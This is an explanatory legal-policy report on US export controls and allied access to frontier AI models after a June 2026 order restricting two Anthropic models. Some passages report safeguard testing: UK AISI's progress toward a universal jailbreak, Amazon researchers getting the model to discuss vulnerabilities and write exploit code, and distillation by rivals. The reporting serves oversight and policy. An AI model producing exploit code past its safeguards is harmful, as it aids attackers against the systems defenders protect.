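# Giving allied countries access to US frontier AI models outside export licensing

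## Background: export licences, frontier models and the June 2026 cut-off

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country and who abroad may have them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on items with both civil and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which it implements through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Until 2026, BIS aimed its AI controls mainly at chips and computing hardware. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He ordered their maker, the San Francisco company Anthropic, to obtain a licence before any foreign national used them, including citizens of allied countries.

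Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later. By then, companies and public bodies in allied countries had lost access to the models in one evening, including some that wanted them for defending their own networks. G7 leaders had also started to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access without individual licences. Designing or judging such a scheme requires an understanding of what access to a model means and what a licence involves.

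### Holding a model and using one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The term has no fixed threshold, and models quickly drop out of the group. Fable 5 led on nearly every benchmark that Anthropic ran in June 2026, but by November the company had released two successors (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*).

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights and the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers work together) make up the entire functioning model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer, remove its safeguards and make more copies. The developer cannot monitor this or recall the copy.

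Almost nobody who uses Claude is in that position. Customers use it remotely by sending a request over the internet to a server, owned by Anthropic or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs the model and returns an answer. Companies that build Claude into their own products do the same through an API, which lets one program call another. The weights stay on the server, and the developer can place other systems between the user and the model. For Fable 5, Anthropic installed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a request involves cyberattacks or most topics in biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

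Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with the classifiers on, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards lifted. A government that asks for "access" to a frontier model could therefore mean a copy of the weights, remote use of the version with fewer safeguards, or the product that any subscriber can buy.

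A rival with remote access can copy part of a model's ability by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is known as distillation, and Anthropic's classifiers try to catch it too. But the developer can end remote access within hours, which it can't do once someone else has the weights. This control is very attractive to a security official in Washington, but an ally that has built its cyber defence on the model will see it as a risk.

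### How BIS licenses an export

The EAR cover several kinds of transaction, and only the first listed below is what most people would call an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* also defines the term to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Older editions of the rules, such as the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR § 734.2* (2014), already contained the definition of reexport.

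| Term | Meaning | Example with an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | A Californian developer sends a model's weights to a server in London |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The operator in London copies the weights to a data centre in Warsaw |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A British ministry that holds the weights passes them to a British bank |
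| Deemed export | Release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | The developer gives its source code to a French engineer in its San Francisco office |
| Licence exception | A published rule that lets a controlled export go ahead without an individual licence if stated conditions are met | BIS lets developers send weights to agencies of listed allies that keep them on approved servers (an invented case) |
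| Is-informed letter | A letter by which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports | Lutnick tells Anthropic that it needs a licence before foreign nationals use Fable 5 |

A foreign person, for these purposes, is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a deemed export to a French engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to France. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which software runs. This exclusion matters a good deal in the dispute over whether using a model remotely is an export.

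Suppose a US developer wants to put a copy of its weights on a server belonging to the Japanese government. It first has to establish whether the weights are subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign products whose controlled US content exceeds 10 or 25 per cent by value, depending on the destination. Published software and information are excluded, so the rules generally don't apply to weights that a developer posts for anyone to download. The weights on the Japanese server would be unpublished and of US origin, so the EAR apply. This gives BIS jurisdiction, but the developer needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one.

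The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code called an Export Control Classification Number. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99. A company unsure how to classify its item can ask BIS, which commits to answering within 14 days. Model weights are awkward to classify because the Biden administration wrote a list entry for them in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

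The developer then checks where the item is going, who will use it and for what. For a listed item, the need for a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination country, so the same chip can need one for China but not for Canada. EAR99 items can go to most of the world without a licence, except to embargoed countries or for forbidden users and uses, such as the military intelligence services of named countries or weapons of mass destruction. The rules on users and uses apply whether or not an item is listed. They also allow BIS to tell a single company in writing that a particular export risks going to such a user or use and now needs a licence.

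Commerce has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government does not publish these letters, and they often come before a wider public rule. So a letter normally limits a licence requirement to a few suspect buyers.

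If a licence is necessary and no exception fits, the developer files an application. The timetable in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* runs in calendar days from registration:

1. BIS has 9 days to check the application and its classification. It can send the application back (because something is missing, or because the export needs no licence), decide it, or refer it to other departments.
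2. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and have 30 days from referral to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its legal basis. One that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days.
4. A department that dislikes the result has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11. After another 5 days for appeal, the Export Administration Review Board, which the Commerce Secretary chairs, has 11 days of its own. A department that loses there has 5 days to take the matter to the President.

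These periods add up to 90 days, the limit within which BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President. The wait can be longer, because the count pauses while BIS gets more information from the applicant or has US officials check on the recipient abroad. It also pauses while BIS seeks a formal assurance from the recipient's government about how the item will be used, or consults other governments where a treaty arrangement calls for it. These last two steps show that government-to-government undertakings already have a place in the process, but they are handled one application at a time and add to the delay.

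Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice between June and November 2026, so a licence that took the full ninety days could easily arrive after the model it named had been replaced.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must send the applicant its reasons within 5 days of that decision, and the applicant then has 20 days to respond. An approval covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. It also covers the recipient's permanent foreign staff unless a licence condition excludes them, so a licence for a Japanese agency would cover a permanent Korean employee of that agency. BIS can revoke any licence, wholly or in part, without notice.

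### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June 2026

Accounts of the June events disagree about when the models appeared. The law firm HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April 2026. According to Anthropic's launch post, the April model was an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch the same day. The April and June models are easy to confuse because the press called both "Mythos", but the confusion obscures the fact that the model Lutnick restricted had been available abroad for only three days.

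Foreign organisations had been using Mythos Preview for somewhat longer. Anthropic first gave it to 12 US technology and financial companies under Project Glasswing, a programme to let defenders find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. It then gave the model to about 40 more US software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that, several weeks before the June order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The episode still damaged trust, and the National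 Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

Before June, allied access depended on a list that a company drew up and officials approved informally, with no licence involved. The European Commission had only just gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

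The US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's model-testing body, had both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic launched it. AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards across a range of dangerous tasks. On 2 June President Trump had also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

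A report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

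The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. It showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders ask. Officials were less worried about the single exploit than about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report when it should have paused access.

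On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A 90-minute deadline followed, but accounts differ on when it began. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) date it from the written order. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and Herrera and Nolan also place the ultimatum before the written order. The earlier time is more likely because, by Anthropic's account, the written order took effect immediately, so it allowed no grace period.

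The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models, including deemed exports. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). As his legal basis, he cited powers over emerging technology and military-intelligence users, which lawyers soon questioned. He gave no details of the threat.

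Is-informed letters usually cover a few suspect customers in one country, but this one covered every foreign person in the world, whatever their nationality or intended use of the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for that. The usual assessment of destination and end user, which normally spares allies, no longer applied.

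Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones in real time, and many of its employees were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The company's wording suggests that existing users of Mythos Preview kept access, but most reports of the cut-off do not distinguish it from the models that were switched off.

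Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials meant to block Fable 5 for everyone, not only foreigners, and used export law because it was available, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by a general shutdown. The sequence of events that Friday supports this reading. According to Anthropic's source, the 1 p.m. demand was to take the models down, and nationality first came up in the letter about four hours later. If that is right, allies lost access as a side effect of an attempt to block everyone. An exemption for allies would then have interfered with that aim, and officials might well have overridden it.

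### From shutdown to return, 12 to 30 June 2026

More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Lutnick that Sunday asking him to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was a poor tool for the purpose, because it kept the model from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using it for cyber defence. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by Tuesday 16 June those talks had ended with the controls still in place. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and President Trump were in the same room at the G7 summit in Évian, where Amodei urged leaders not to diverge in how they regulate AI.

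Nobody outside the administration knew what would restore access to the models. On 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement or grant a licence, and who would decide. Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

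Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, two weeks after it was issued (Mayer Brown mistakenly says one week). He wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Japanese engineer at a listed American utility could now use the model, but one at a utility in Osaka still could not. Fable 5, the safer version, remained under export control for everyone.

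On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, which is odd because the old ones had been the ground for the order. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. DW, citing Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

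Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model, only to the approved US organisations. It wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, domestic and international. No export rule barred foreign partners by then, but Anthropic was still waiting for the US government's agreement before giving them access, so allies' access to Mythos 5 again depended on an informal list.

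Foreign users may also be easier to cut off next time. HSF Kramer noticed that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. In June the company could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, and its American customers were among those who pushed hardest for the order to be reversed. A developer that knows its users' nationalities could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

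The British law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* described the result for UK organisations as a single point of failure that nobody in the UK, including the government, controls. It observed that a domestic dispute in the United States is enough to trigger that failure, even if the United States is not hostile. An individual licence would do little to solve this, since BIS can take 90 days or more to grant one and can revoke it immediately. The informal list is quicker, but it gives foreign partners no commitment that they can hold the US government to. How can the United States give its allies access to frontier models without making them wait for a licence or leaving them exposed to a sudden cut-off by letter?

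## Establishing whether a licence is needed at all

Allies need an exemption only where the law requires a licence, which depends on three conditions. The EAR must cover the model, giving a foreign user access must count as an export, reexport or in-country transfer, and a rule or letter must require a licence for that transaction. In his June directive, Lutnick assumed that all three were met. The most contested assumption is that using a model over the internet is an export. If it isn't, neither of the powers he cited applies to an ally who never receives the weights.

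### The powers Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR authorises BIS to send an is-informed letter about specific exports, reexports or transfers that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence use or user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia.

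Section 4817 is the better basis for a worldwide order. Congress did not limit the section to particular countries, and it listed informing a person of a licence requirement, as Lutnick did, as an example of an interim control. But the section covers only technology identified through an interagency process that must include a public comment period. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic three days after the models came out, so nobody can have had time to comment on those models specifically. The government could answer that Commerce asked for comments on the broad category of AI in 2018. A court would then have to decide whether that request was specific enough to cover one company's model.

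The word "technology" causes a further problem. ECRA defines it as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, such as a product or software. The drawings for a radar qualify because an engineer needs them to build it. Lutnick's letter did not identify anything that requires Fable 5 for its development, production or use. If he meant the model itself, Mayer Brown observes, Commerce was treating a model as controlled technology for the first time; the earlier AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. The EAR's definition of technology does contain the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

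Section 744.22(b) avoids this difficulty because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, including software. Its weakness is that the risk has to involve military intelligence in one of the listed countries. The government would argue that diversion is indirect by nature, because Chinese military intelligence would not open an account in its own name and could use a borrowed account in Lyon as effectively as one in Shenzhen. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give a finding of risk some factual basis.

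That argument is reasonable for accounts the developer cannot check, but much weaker for users whose identity and purpose it knows. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the directive cut off AISI while it was evaluating the models. A British government laboratory seems an unlikely channel to Chinese or Russian intelligence. In addition, the power is over "specific" exports, which fits badly with an order covering every foreign person in the world. An allied agency with verified users would have a good case against a letter that rested on this section alone.

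### The case that remote use is not an export

According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick applied laws about transferring sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. BIS had taken a different view of remote use for 17 years, in three advisory opinions answering companies' questions.

In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered a business that rented out computing capacity over the internet. Customers stored data or ran programs on the provider's machines, and the provider could not see what they were running. BIS concluded that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. It followed that the provider had no duty to ask about customers' nationality, whereas the June order required Anthropic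 to know its customers' nationality.

BIS still applies the EAR to any controlled software the provider sends the customer, and to unpublished manuals and technical help on using the system. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, even if no item moves. BIS has since extended this rule to support for the military-intelligence services of listed countries. It can therefore already control a service without calling it an export, but only when the service helps those users, so the rule would not cover a French bank checking its own code.

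The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned a cloud company's foreign IT administrators. According to a summary by the Export Compliance Training Institute, BIS confirmed that letting a foreign national monitor and maintain the servers is not a deemed export of the customers' content stored there. Giving that employee other controlled software or technology can still be a deemed export. The opinion therefore helps a model developer's customers more than the developer's own foreign engineers, who may work with the weights or source code directly.

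In the third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the provider supplied the software as well as the computers. Customers used all of an application's features on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. A model API works in much the same way, since the user sends a prompt and gets text back.

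In 2014, BIS considered whether government users in countries outside a list of favoured destinations needed a licence to use specially restricted encryption software remotely. It saw no basis for requiring one if the software stayed on a server in the United States. If those governments could use restricted software without a licence, it is difficult to explain why a close ally should need one to use a model that appears on no control list.

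Companies have relied heavily on these opinions, and Mayer Brown noted at the end of June that all three were still on the BIS website.

### A bill that would supply the missing power

Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS control remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act* from the bill tracker The Lobby. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that a companion bill from Senator David McCormick was already before the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

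The House text of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities ECRA covers, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to access an item in another place, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill's sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Lawler thought Commerce lacked the power to control remote access, but Lutnick used that power five months later.

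Supporters of the bill talked almost entirely about China. One cosponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that it covered only foreign persons of concern, from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text the House passed contains no such list and can apply to any foreign person. BIS could therefore require a licence for a French bank's use of a model once the Secretary had made the finding of risk. Enacting the bill would make an order like the June directive much easier to defend, even though an ally might welcome the bill as proof that the directive was unlawful.

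The bill also leaves section 4817 unchanged. If Commerce based a future letter on emerging-technology powers, the letter could still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, unless Commerce also relied on the bill's new general power over remote access.

### How the government could reply

A government lawyer would probably begin with the limits of the advisory opinions. BIS tied its 2009 answer to the facts in the request and warned that different facts could bring different obligations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) also cautioned clients that the opinion was limited to those facts. The 2009 provider rented out only computing capacity and could not see what its customers did with it, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, screens requests and keeps the traffic for 30 days.

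The 2014 opinion is harder to distinguish, but in it BIS wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context" even though there was no export of software. An ordinary application returns the customer's own data in a new form, whereas Mythos 5 can return information the customer never had, such as working code to exploit an unknown flaw. If the code or explanation it returns is controlled technology, that output has crossed the border, and the government can treat it as an export without treating remote use in general as one.

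Another argument concerns what remote access lets a user do. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were on a local hard drive. A control meant to keep a capability from an adversary makes little sense if the adversary can rent that capability. But a developer can still withdraw a model it only rents out.

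The pending bill is weak evidence that the 2018 statute does not already cover remote access. Courts give little weight to what members of Congress in 2026 think a 2018 statute means, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt about existing law. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. The debate was also mostly about Chinese companies renting chips, where the user supplies the program and the American side supplies only computing power.

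These points offer a serious defence of a narrow order. Commerce could plausibly require a licence before Anthropic lets unverified foreign users obtain exploit code, but it would struggle to show that a Canadian lawyer drafting a contract with Fable 5 receives controlled technology. The June letter covered both kinds of use. Under current law, the better view is that remote use alone is not an export.

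### Whether a model's answers need a licence

The government's best argument depends on the model's outputs, which creates a problem for developers even if BIS never sends another letter. The State Department controls defence-related technical data under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Both the ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content and function. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that it therefore doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote the information.

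The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an ITAR specialist to question models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked plainly, without jailbreaks. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they withheld the categories for security reasons, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The tests also didn't measure how often ordinary users receive controlled information.

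Just Security argues that when a foreign user receives a controlled answer, the exporter is the developer, because it decides who may use the model and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model. The 2009 advisory opinion provides a partial defence, because BIS concluded that a computing provider is not the exporter of data when a customer exports the results of its own work. The cases differ, however, in that the provider could not see its customers' applications, while a developer's model composes the answer.

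The exclusion for published information will cover many of a model's answers, since models learn largely from public text, but Just Security gives reasons why it can't cover them all. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, or extrapolate beyond them. Some training data may not meet the legal tests for publication. And an answer to one user is not available to the public merely because anyone could have asked the question.

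Checking each answer in real time is not feasible. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and whether it needs a licence depends on who receives it. In the article's examples, information that could go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence might need one for a South African in the United States, and the rules might forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia at all. Users can also lie about who and where they are.

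Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued guidance on this when the article appeared. The article urges regulators to concentrate on the most sensitive fields and to take account of what foreign models can already produce. For a partner network, permission to use a model therefore does not necessarily cover every answer it gives. A BIS rule could authorise answers under the EAR but not the export of missile data under the ITAR.

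### The Legion lawsuit

One customer has asked a court to decide whether the June directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026 (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic is not a party to the case. Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web.

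Legion alleges that the directive exceeds ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The ECRA claim directly raises the questions about technology, destination and remote access. The emergency-powers act was not one of the two grounds that Mayer Brown found in the letter, so Legion may have included it to stop the government from falling back on it. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court set aside an agency's action as unlawful or arbitrary, but ECRA exempts most actions taken under it from such review. Legion could still argue that Commerce acted wholly outside its powers, though such claims are hard to win.

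Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to block it with a preliminary injunction. A week after Legion sued, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement. As of early December 2026 there was no reported ruling, and the government has an obvious argument that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that a defendant can't usually end a case by stopping conduct it remains free to resume. It helps Legion that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls and that, as the law firm Steptoe notes, the models returned under conditions Anthropic had accepted. Still, an ally should not count on this case to settle whether remote use is an export.

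### What the November 2026 rule controls

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force a rule on "remote access", a name that could cause confusion with the June dispute. The rule is about renting chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) describes it as covering chips and servers, and as meant to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of stopping companies from countries of concern training advanced models on US chips.

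Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips, and related equipment, software and technology, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

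"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and BIS adds linked data centres together when applying it.

Morrison Foerster says the provision applies worldwide and depends on where the customer is headquartered. On that reading, a data centre near Paris could fall under it by renting enough chips to the French subsidiary of a Chinese company. Johnson instead describes the restricted data centres as being in embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some US-headquartered recipients. A partner in one of those countries could find it easier to use an American model than to buy the chips to run one.

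These rules do not require a licence for a person who sends prompts to Claude. The duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The one uncertain case is a developer that uses a large amount of computing power to answer requests from a Chinese-owned customer, because BIS might say that the data centre was providing computing power "for" that customer. Even then, the licence would be for the data centre's chips, and a customer whose headquarters and parent company are in an allied country would not trigger the requirement.

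BIS attached a condition about remote customers to the physical chip rather than declaring that renting a chip over the internet is an export, which is some evidence of how it reads the law. Before 2009, it similarly let companies export certain computers under a licence exception on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran and some other countries did not use them, even remotely. Under the rule, data centres that already serve the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat about later shipments of equipment.

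The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that BIS has materially narrowed the freedom that the advisory opinions gave cloud companies, without entirely overturning those opinions. Under the older position on hosted software, which Wiley describes much as the 2014 opinion did, there is no export if foreign users can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. That position still favours remote users of AI models. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could change it.

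### Three cases

The answers below are based on the rules as of early December 2026. They assume that the model's outputs contain no controlled information and that no user is on a sanctions or restricted-party list.

| Case | Is it an export? | Licence needed now? | Licence needed if Commerce repeated the June letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French bank uses a model remotely | Disputed, probably not | No | Disputed |
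| A Canadian employee of a US customer uses a model | Disputed, probably not | No | Disputed |
| A British agency receives a model's weights | Yes | No, unless another entry on the control list covers them | Yes, unless a court rejected the letter's worldwide reach |

The French bank sends prompts to a server in Virginia and receives text. No rule or letter now requires a licence for that, so the bank can use the model even if a court would call its use an export. If Commerce sent another letter, the bank could cite the advisory opinions, and the government could cite the model's answers. The developer would risk civil and criminal penalties if it wrongly sided with the bank, so it would very likely cut off the bank's access before the question was settled, as Anthropic did in June.

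Suppose instead that the developer runs the model in a data centre in Frankfurt. The developer has then exported the weights to Germany, and any licence question is the same as in the British case. The bank's use of the model does not move the weights again.

If the Canadian employee works from Vancouver, her position is like the French bank's, even though her employer is American. If she works in San Jose, the government would have to show a deemed export, which covers technology and source code but not object code. Typing into a chat window gives her no technology or source code, so the government's case is weaker still. The June letter nevertheless covered her. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers with foreign users to review their access controls.

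However, if a Canadian engineer works for the developer and her work gives her the model's source code or unpublished technical details, the developer has released them to her, and BIS has clear authority over that release. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

Sending weights to the British agency is an export on any reading of the rules, because a copy of an unpublished American item leaves the country, but it may not need a licence. The November 2026 rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights from the control list. If no other entry applies, the weights are EAR99 and can go to a British agency without a licence. BIS could require one through a new list entry or another letter, without first having to establish that export controls cover remote access. The EAR would still apply after delivery,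 so a new requirement could also cover the agency's transfer of the weights to a British bank or a Polish ministry.

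## Legal routes inside export-control law

If Commerce restored a licence requirement for models, allies would want a route that doesn't require an application for each one. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found that BIS processed licence applications more slowly on average over that period, which would make such a route more attractive.

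If the licence requirement comes from the control list, BIS can write an exception for allies into its regulations, but an exception may not help if the requirement comes from a letter. In his June letter, Lutnick cited two powers, one of which was the provision on military-intelligence users. The EAR allow almost no licence exceptions to requirements under that provision. He also demanded an "individually-validated license", which seems to rule out exceptions altogether. An ally facing a similar order needs Commerce to narrow or withdraw the letter.

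| Route | Who decides | Wait for the ally | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence exception written for model weights | BIS, by published rule | None once the rule is in force | A new rule, or a letter to the developer |
| Exemption by letter | The Commerce Secretary | Two weeks in June 2026 | Another letter, immediately |
| Strategic Trade Authorization, an existing exception for allies | BIS, which must first open it to the item | None once it is open | A new rule, or a letter to the developer |
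| Validated end-user status | An interagency committee | 30 days from a complete application, in principle | A majority vote of the committee |
| Temporary 0Y521 classification with an exception for allies | Commerce, with Defense and State | None once the entry is in force | It lapses after a year unless BIS renews it |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written an allied exemption for model weights once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS promised the best American models to "secure and responsible foreign entities" while keeping them from adversaries. Most of the rule was about chips. For models, it added an entry to the control list, one licence exception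 and a set of security conditions.

The entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's ability, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The firm estimated that the threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the day had used, so the entry covered no existing model.

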